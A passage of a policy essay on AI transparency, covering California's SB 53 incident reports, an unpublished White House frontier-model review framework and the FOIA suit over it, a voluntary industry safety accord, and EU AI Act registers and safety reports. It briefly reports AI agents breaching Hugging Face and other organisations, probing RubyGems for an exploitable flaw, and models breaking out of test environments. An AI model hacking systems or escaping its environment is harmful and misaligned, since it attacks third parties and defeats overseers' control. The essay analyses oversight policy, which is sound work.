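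A more awkward worry is that criminals may imitate an attack after reading a detailed account of it. According to the Assembly's background paper, however, most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, and the agents stood out for their speed. Copying the attack would have required a comparable model with reduced safeguards, which was harder to get than the 23-page account. If companies expect criminals to have such models soon, they have a reason to warn potential victims early.

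Early accounts can also be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI's first post called the AI mainly responsible a "pre-release model", and a week later the company had to explain that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. This public correction did the company little harm.

The effect on candour is more serious here. OpenAI published more than the law required and then faced senators' demands and a state lawsuit, while developers that said nothing attracted no comparable attention. Arnold and Llerena had predicted in July that under voluntary reporting, the open companies would draw the most scrutiny. The next company to find something similar in its logs may therefore disclose less. Confidential reports would protect it less than they seem to, since OES can forward them to other state agencies and SB 53 doesn't protect a company from being sued over what it reports. A reporting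 duty that applied to every developer would at least stop companies from gaining by staying silent.

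## The White House framework for reviewing models, which was not published

The White House finished a framework for reviewing new AI models at the end of July 2026 and showed it only to the companies taking part. After the Hugging Face breach, outside lawyers could read SB 53 and argue that its definition of an incident was too narrow, but no outsider could examine the federal framework this way. Earlier disputes were mostly about what companies should reveal. This one was about the government's own procedure, and groups that disagree about company secrets signed the same letter of protest.

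### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to build two things, one of which was a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can hack and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross that threshold.

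The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners". These partners would get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. The government therefore gets the model first, then the partners, then the public. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, noted that a draft from May would have allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

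The order requires only the benchmarking to be classified. It doesn't require officials to publish the framework or to keep it secret, and it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the secret threshold with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department gave companies reason to wonder how voluntary the arrangement would be. It used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing in the lawsuit described below. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both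 models for everyone.

The department let an unnamed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 in late June after talks with the administration. All of this happened before the framework existed, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for review would have remembered it.

### What leaked

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the three companies submitted joint edits. On 4 August, officials went over the resulting framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* first reported that it would not be shared with anyone else.

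Accounts of who attended differ. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cited a source who said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. There was more than one meeting, so both may be right. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that officials told the companies they would hold a public event later in the month to promote the framework.

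The public knows the contents only from people who attended or heard about these meetings. By their account, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model while it stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it.

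The company's own employees would also have limited access to the model during those 30 days. This could be the framework's most important rule, because internal use is the hardest thing for outsiders to see, as the fight over SB 53's quarterly summaries showed. A real limit on internal use, even for a month, would be a substantial safety measure. But outsiders can't tell whether the limit is a firm condition or a loose request, or whether any company has had to follow it.

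More than two months after the meetings, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The reasons for keeping it private

The White House declined to comment to Axios. A day earlier, an unnamed official had told Axios that the administration wasn't going to "broadcast them to everyone" just because "things are unclassified". This was a weak reason for withholding the document, but it suggested that officials didn't consider it classified.

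Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, came closer to giving a reason for not publishing the framework at a security conference on the day of the meetings. CyberScoop (2026) reported that he said officials wanted defenders to have the technology quickly, but that there were "obviously specific security concerns" and that industry had been "very sensitive to this as well". Cairncross was describing the order in general and didn't explain how publishing the framework would cause harm.

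The usual argument for this kind of secrecy is that published criteria help adversaries, and this is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. Some tasks in a test of hacking ability may involve methods that work against real systems. A foreign government could learn from the threshold which abilities American officials find hardest to defend against and which models are most worth stealing. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also train its model to score just below the threshold.

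The argument is much weaker for the rest of the framework. An adversary seems to gain little from knowing which agency leads a review, how long the review lasts or how a company can object to the result. The layout of the high-security environment might be worth hiding, but officials could black out those details.

Some specialists would publish even the tests. In August, Jake Taylor called for public, standardised testing tools. He was the founding director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models under agreements with developers. According to Protect Democracy's summary, he thinks trusted and independent standards matter more than any risk from disclosure.

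A columnist at Semafor pointed out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars for safety. The columnist thought the administration probably didn't have much to hide yet, because officials were still working out how to evaluate these models.

### Smaller companies and senators

Companies that officials hadn't briefed had to decide whether to volunteer for a process they couldn't read about. Semafor reported concern in the industry that these companies might not take part.

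Developers of open-weight models disagree about whether their exclusion from the framework helps them. Avoiding review could help firms trying to catch up with the leaders, but customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Even the developers aren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exclusion would also exempt the Chinese open-weight models that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most.

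Several business people made similar complaints in statements supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check AI systems for safety, said investors can put a price on burdensome rules, but not on "an unknowable regulatory regime". Arthur Rothrock runs Legion, a legal software company that lost access to two Anthropic models without notice on 12 June. He said that about 100 organisations reportedly get early access to covered models, and that he can't find out whether his competitors are among them. Early access is a commercial advantage and officials help decide who gets it, so Rothrock's point isn't wrong just because these witnesses have money at stake.

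Five senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration on 3 August, the day before the meetings. Senator Schiff's office (2026) published the letter, which asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". The senators wanted to know:

- what standards officials use to decide that a model is too risky, and under what legal authority
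- which officials make the decision
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can present evidence or appeal

They worried mainly about competition with China. They feared that customers would switch to Chinese models if they couldn't predict when an American one might disappear, and said that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June suspension. This commercial argument for public rules doesn't depend on any view about whether AI is dangerous.

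Josh Becker, a California state senator, was considering a bill on AI standards that could overlap with the federal framework. In his statement for the lawsuit, he wrote that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". California's legislative session closed at about the time Protect Democracy went to court, so even a prompt release would have come too late for that session's votes.

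### The letter of 9 September

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter, signed by 28 organisations, asking the president to publish the framework. The table groups the signatories by their main work, though several would fit in more than one row.

| Type of organisation | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 2 | Americans for Responsible Innovation; The Alliance for Secure AI |
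| Technology policy and digital rights | 7 | Center for Democracy and Technology; Design It For Us; Fight for the Future; Free Press Action; New America's Open Technology Institute; Public Knowledge; The Tech Oversight Project |
| Open government and civil liberties | 6 | Advocacy for Principled Action in Government; Common Cause; Demand Progress; Government Information Watch; Project On Government Oversight; Restore The Fourth – Action |
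| Consumers, civil rights, disability and workers | 6 | Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network; Consumer Federation of America; National Association of Voice Actors; National Consumers League; National Fair Housing Alliance; Public Citizen |
| Free-market or conservative-leaning | 2 | Americans for Prosperity; R Street Institute |
| Other | 5 | Center for American Progress; Center for Oil & Gas Organizing; Inclusive Abundance Action; Public Good Group; X-Lab |

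The groups hold an unusually wide range of views, because an organization can ask to see the rules whether it wants stronger oversight or less of it. The National Fair Housing Alliance works on the kind of discrimination that advocates concerned with harms want companies to disclose, while ARI has asked for confidential federal filings about automated AI research. The R Street Institute dislikes the review itself, which its fellow Adam Thierer called a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

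In the full letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories accept that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security. But they say the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They don't ask for the results of any review or the names of the trusted partners.

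They also don't say whether "standards" includes the threshold at which a model is covered. If it does, they are asking for something the June order classifies. If it doesn't, outsiders could read the whole framework and still not know how dangerous a model has to be to be covered. This vagueness probably helped so many groups agree, but officials could use it to publish very little and say they had done what the letter asked.

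The signatories give three reasons, which members of the coalition would probably rank differently. A framework shared only with the largest companies could strengthen their hold on the market and help them capture their regulator. Congress needs to see the framework because it is writing its own rules. The government will have early access to very powerful technology and the power to restrict everyone else's access.

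Several prominent groups did not sign the letter, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and METR on the safety side, and EPIC, Data & Society, the AI Now Institute and the ACLU, which work mainly on present harms. No AI developer signed. Not signing is weak evidence of a group's position, since AI Now had already criticised the secrecy and Protect Democracy, which also did not sign, was suing over it. Only two or three of the signatories work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI, so the letter is better evidence of the views of open-government groups and advocates focused on present harms than of the views of safety advocates.

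### AI Now's wider objection

Aya Ibrahim's complaint about the benchmarks, mentioned at the start, goes further than the coalition's request. Even if the framework were published, a reader might learn that a model must pass a hacking test, but not whether the test was any good. Ibrahim noted that the government's evaluations are secret as well. If companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, and governments or early users were using them, "we wouldn't know", she said in comments republished by the AI Now Institute. She also objected that outsiders cannot see which firms are shaping the framework.

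That last request would be the easiest to meet. Naming the companies that edited the draft can't help anyone attack a computer, and it could help readers judge whether the largest developers had written rules to suit themselves. Judging the benchmarks is harder because experts would need to see at least some of the tasks. The senators asked about independent experts, and outsiders with security clearances could fill that role by examining the tests and publishing an opinion on their quality. The public would have to trust those experts but wouldn't have to rely entirely on the NSA and the companies.

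### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the companies involved. It wrote to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. It also requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the government had launched in July.

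Agencies have ten days to decide whether to expedite an urgent request. The cyber office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", and the science office asked the requester to send the request another way. The Commerce Department and the Treasury missed the deadline.

Protect Democracy sued all four in the federal court in Washington on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) leaves out the classified benchmarks and thresholds and asks only for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". The request is narrower than Ibrahim's objection and clearer than the coalition's letter. Protect Democracy wanted the records by 30 September, when a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was due to expire. GOLD EAGLE relies on that law's protections from liability, and the group argued that Congress should know how the programme worked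 before deciding whether to renew them.

The science office released the first documents within two weeks, 132 pages that *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes as almost entirely redacted. Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September the two sides told the court that they had narrowed the request to four categories of records.

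On 30 October the cyber office answered for all four agencies and refused to release any records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the office's letter and the attached index, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

| Records withheld | Number | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 1 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
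| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Emails, and one Commerce Department letter, telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model before release; 25 June to 17 September | 28 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects classified national security information, and the office wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret. The government relied on the 2015 cybersecurity law, which Protect Democracy had wanted the public to debate with access to these records. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government invoked it because the lists of trusted partners came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers internal advice, including communications with the president and legal advice.

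According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. Several of the government's claims are open to question.

In August, an official had reportedly described the framework as unclassified, but Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified material. Someone may have classified the document later, or the official may have been imprecise, and the index doesn't show which.

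The office also said it could not separate out any part of the records for release. In effect, it claimed that no paragraph of a seven-page framework, which officials had discussed with private companies, was safe for the public to read. This is hard to believe, because a document that short has little room for technical detail once it has covered deadlines, definitions and responsibilities.

Exemption 5 does not easily cover a finished policy. The Supreme Court held in 1975, in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck*, that agencies can't use it to withhold the final decisions they apply, because the act is meant to prevent "secret law". The government may have a stronger argument if it claims the presidential communications privilege, which can also cover final documents.

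The draft order is the only record the government listed as showing the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If no other such record exists, outsiders won't learn the legal basis unless the court orders the draft's release. The index lists no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November. A judge in such a case can read the withheld pages in private, and so may eventually check independently whether publishing the framework would be dangerous.

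### Secret findings and secret rules

In the cryptography case, the companies and the government kept findings secret. A finding is what a test shows about a particular model, such as that it can break a certain kind of encryption. The framework is a set of rules that determine which models officials test, who does the testing, what happens to a model that fails, and how its developer can object. The arguments for keeping findings secret don't apply well to these rules.

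Publishing a finding can be dangerous, as with the model that helps someone make a pathogen. Rules rarely contain such dangerous information. Keeping them secret also does a kind of harm that keeping findings secret doesn't, because people who can't read a rule can't tell whether officials are breaking it. If the government cleared one company's model in five days and held another company's similar model for 30, the second company might suspect favouritism, but outsiders would have no published rules to check the decisions against.

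Private findings are also easier to accept when the rules are public. SB 53's incident reports are confidential, but anyone can read the rules that govern them and criticise their design. That explains why ARI can favour confidential filings by companies and still lead a campaign to publish the government's framework. ARI wrote on X, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

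In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its test results. If those reports are right, the federal government has become more secretive about both its rules and its findings in the same summer.

Ibrahim's objection is hard to meet in full because benchmarks serve as rules but can also be hazardous to publish. Driving examiners publish what they test and what counts as a fail, but not the exact route for each test. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of ability it measures and how it sets the threshold, while keeping the tasks secret.

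The case for secrecy about trusted partners is also mixed. There is a serious reason to withhold their names, because thieves could use a list to learn which organisations hold a powerful unreleased model. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would not carry that risk, and neither would explaining to a company why officials turned it down.

The administration could reply that a voluntary framework isn't a rule, and that two parties to a private arrangement needn't publish its terms. Cairncross described the order as an attempt to avoid regulation. But Legion never volunteered and still lost its models in June, and companies outside the arrangement can't volunteer for a process they haven't seen.

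A better defence of not publishing the framework is that testing methods change quickly, and officials need room to improvise before they commit publicly. That might justify a delay of some months. After that, they could publish a dated version and update it, as SB 53 requires large developers to do with their safety frameworks.

### The accord of 29 September

Eight weeks after deciding to keep the framework private, the administration published a different agreement in full. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump posted the two-page text on his social network.

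The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for unauthorised hacking, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors will oversee all of it and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is public, so anyone can see how little it requires of companies. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The framework may constrain companies more, but the public cannot check because it was not published.

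The companies' findings under the accord will stay mostly private. The auditors report to the committee of directors, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the reports or send them to the government. Directors can order repairs, which readers of a public report can't do. But directors also have a duty to the company, and an unfavorable audit could hurt its share price or help people who are suing it.

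On 3 December the White House said the six companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards have to be ready. Unless the companies choose to publish the audit results, outsiders will probably have to wait for the audit reports that Illinois will require large developers to publish from 2028.

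## The EU AI Act, with its public register and confidential reports

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both public disclosure and confidential reporting. Unlike the White House framework, it is a statute that anyone can read. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, lending or policing, must enter them in a register that will be mostly public. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models send detailed safety reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on those models, and publish much less. This roughly matches what harms advocates and safety advocates each tend to want, with one large exception for police and border agencies.

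Article numbers in the table follow the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The measures come from the Code of Practice, a 2025 guide to complying with the Act that model developers can choose to sign.

| Document | Legal basis | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Register entry for a high-risk system | Articles 49(1) and 71 | Anyone |
| Entry for a listed system that its provider considers not high-risk | Article 49(2) | Anyone |
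| Entry for a public body's use of a high-risk system | Article 49(3) | Anyone |
| Any of these entries for police, migration, asylum or border systems | Article 49(4) | The Commission and the national authorities that supervise those systems |
| Entry for a test in real-world conditions | Articles 60 and 71(4) | The Commission and national supervisors, unless the provider agrees to publish it |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Article 55; Measures 7.1 to 7.7 | The AI Office |
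| Summary of that report | Measure 10.2 | Anyone, if the signatory has to publish one |
| Summary of training data | Article 53(1)(d) | Anyone |
| Serious-incident report on a high-risk system | Article 73 | National supervisors |
| Serious-incident report on one of the largest models | Article 55(1)(c); Measures 9.1 to 9.3 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### What the public register will contain

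Providers must register a high-risk system before they put it on the market. *Annex VIII* lists the required entries: the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on sale. Providers also upload the instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the Act. Under *Article 71*, the public part of the register must be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so researchers could download the entries and compare them, whereas the ACLU's researchers in New York had to search employers' websites.

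The instructions for use may be the most useful item. Article 13 requires them to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. A jobseeker could therefore learn something about age bias, which New York's audits leave out.

The register lists products but includes little information about who uses them. Only public bodies have to register their use of a high-risk system. A private employer must tell applicants that it is using one but doesn't have to register that use, so an applicant may not know which entry to look up. A public body's entry includes summaries of its assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights and of any data protection assessment. A person whose benefits claim went through such a system could read what the agency thought might go wrong.

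Systems that run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, stay out of the EU database, and their providers register them nationally.

### The closed section

The European Commission's *Article 49* puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a "secure non-public section" of the database. Only the Commission and the national authorities named in Article 74(8) can read it. According to *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024), countries must choose a data protection authority, or a body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise these systems. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* limits each of these authorities to its own country's entries, so only the Commission can see whether police in several countries have bought the same product.

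The closed entries also contain less information than the public ones. Supervisors can see a product's name and purpose, but not how it works or whom it might harm. *Annex II*, an annotated copy of the list by Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and border control in Europe, marks the omitted fields. Providers of police and border systems leave out the operating logic, the declaration of compliance and the instructions for use. The agencies that use the systems leave out both impact summaries.

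Supervisors can get the rest in other ways. Police forces still have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and send the result to the supervising authority, which can also demand technical documents. If a police or immigration authority built the system itself, the documents stay on its premises, and only supervisors with security clearance may read them or a copy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*.

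This is probably the most important exception in the law for harms advocates, because the closed section covers systems used on people with little power to object. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses the reliability of evidence, estimates whether someone will commit a crime, or helps officials decide asylum claims. A jobseeker who distrusts an employer's software can apply elsewhere, but an asylum applicant generally can't choose another authority, may not speak the language, and could face deportation if the claim fails.

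Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, though EU or national law can restrict that right. Like the notices in Colorado, an explanation covers only one decision about one person. Lawyers, journalists and campaigners would normally look for patterns across decisions on applicants' behalf, but they can't read the closed section of the register either, which makes decisions harder to contest for the people who most need help doing so.

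When the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition of digital rights and migrants' rights groups, objected that it exempted police and migration authorities from public transparency. The 2026 amendments left the exemption in place.

The recital gives no reason for the secrecy. Article 78, on confidentiality, comes closer to one by protecting "public and national security interests" and information whose release could jeopardise criminal proceedings. One possible argument is that a passport forger who knew which facial recognition product a border force used could buy a copy and practise fooling it.

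That is a good reason to withhold the product's name, but not to hide the fact that a country uses software to assess asylum claims, or a summary of the dangers its own officials identified. The drafters could have published the agency, the purpose and the impact summary, and kept the product confidential. Instead, the closed section records the product and leaves out the summary. The closed section also omits the operating logic, the field most useful to someone trying to evade the system, so publishing the rest would be less dangerous than it sounds.

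Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act and will appear in neither section.

### The 2025 proposal to cut registration

In November 2025, before the register was in use, the Commission proposed changes to the Act known as the digital omnibus on AI. One change would have removed a class of entries from the register. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is on the Act's list, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Article 49(2) still requires the provider to register the system. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement.

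The duty matters because employers in New York can exempt themselves without leaving any record, whereas a provider in the EU must do so publicly.

Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both put the duty back, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing on the final deal. Parliament passed the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), and it was in force by the end of July (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

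Legislators did delete two fields from these entries: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the countries where it is available. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VIII* preserves both in its copy of the original list. Readers will still see which exemption a company claims but not its reasoning, which stays in the company's files for officials to inspect. For police and border systems, the closed entry doesn't even record which exemption the provider claimed. Some of New York's problem also remains, because a company that thinks its software isn't on the Act's list doesn't have to register anything.

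The omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into other products from 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, nobody can say whether affected people will use the register.

### The safety reports sent to the AI Office

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, and the Code of Practice sets out how. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will treat a company that follows the Code as complying with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose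 AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show its compliance another way.

For each model, signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report. The measures in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) ask for far more than SB 53's confidential reports do:

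- Measure 7.1 covers how the model works and how the company uses it, including for developing other models.
- Measure 7.2 requires a detailed case that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that case would fail.
- Measure 7.3 covers test results, safeguards and their limitations, and the company's plans for the model over the next six months.
- Measure 7.4 covers reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any.
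- Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the risks, such as a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

Measure 7.3 also requires at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and officials can ask for more. Random selection makes it harder for a company to pick only flattering examples.

Under Measure 7.7, companies must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, so the report isn't a request for approval. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Companies update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

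The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that bind the company. If the US government classified findings like those on cryptography in December 2026, for example, an American company might have to remove them from the copy it sends to the Office.

Under Article 78, officials must protect trade secrets in the reports, collect only strictly necessary information, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. They can share it with foreign regulators who have agreed to keep it confidential, and they can still issue warnings. Deletion makes a leak less likely, but it would also destroy the record that could show whether a company's earlier predictions were right.

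Members of the public can ask the Commission for documents it holds. Under the EU's general access rules, the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's exemption for incident reports has no such public-interest test. It is hard to predict how the Commission would apply the test to a Model Report.

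### The summary the public gets

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also notes an exemption for models that are as safe as one the company has already assessed.

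The company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, so a developer that believes outsiders can't help reduce a risk has an excuse to publish nothing. The measure also requires no standard format or central website. Leading developers already publish model cards, and one of these could count as the summary, but readers can't easily tell whether the company meant it to. It is therefore hard to say which signatories have published a summary under the Code. Europeans may well learn more about a large developer's newest models from the reports that SB 53 requires than from the Code's summaries.

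The Act itself imposes a firmer publication duty. Article 53(1)(d) requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many have published very little, and some nothing. Journalists could report this because anyone can check whether a summary has been published, whereas only the AI Office would know if a developer failed to send its Model Report.

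### How the Code was drafted

Independent experts drafted the Code over about nine months, with comments from developers, civil society and other experts. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, dropped the performance targets that companies would have had to measure themselves against and "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead. Officials would therefore learn a lot about each company but have no common scale for comparing them. The Commission's draft transparency chapter only encouraged signatories to consider publishing their documentation.

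Harms advocates' best-known objection to that draft was about which risks it covered. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that assessing discrimination had become optional. The final safety chapter concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. So even if a Model Report leaked, it might contain little about discrimination.

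The experts who led work on the safety chapter gave their wider views in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected only about five to 15 companies to have to follow the chapter. They wanted regular updates to the Code, 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, and a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, who would have the right to go public in some circumstances. None of their recommendations would have made companies publish more. Like many safety advocates, they seem to have trusted mainly in a stronger regulator, though they didn't discuss the alternative of more public disclosure.

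### Serious incidents

Until mid-2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), is much broader than California's. It covers a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which can include discrimination.

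Providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. If an incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must tell the national bodies that protect them. Draft guidance the Commission released for comment in autumn 2025 would narrow the reporting duty (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that only significant, large-scale interference with rights would count, such as biometric software that often misidentifies people from certain backgrounds. Misidentifying one person once probably wouldn't qualify. Even when an incident is reported, neither the people affected nor the public would necessarily hear about it.

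Developers of the largest models report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under Measure 9.2 of the Code, a report should cover the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the company's response, and an analysis of the cause, including the model's outputs. Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other harm. The Commission's reporting template, like the Code, states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

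OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, although California's law didn't require the company to report it. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no report on two other incidents. One was the hijacking of the German website. The other became public in September, when independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm that and described the agents' tasks as harmless.

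Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since the Act is unclear about how severe an event must be. Whatever the reason, the RubyGems case was not reported through the confidential channel and became known only when outsiders published about it.

The Act may not cover every case in which a model breaks out of a testing environment. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One model in that breach was already public, and it would be easier to argue that the Act does not cover a similar attack by unreleased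 models alone.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, and fine companies up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini). The Next Web reported that the unit using these powers had 36 people, about a third of the number the Code's drafters had recommended.

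The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the office wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published their training-data summary. A company that ignores a request can receive another, and then a fine.

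In October Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays Euronews' report that these concerned the Hugging Face breach and the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match those of August, so these may be the same requests. Unlike journalists and researchers, the AI Office can require an answer, but most of that answer will stay confidential under Article 78.

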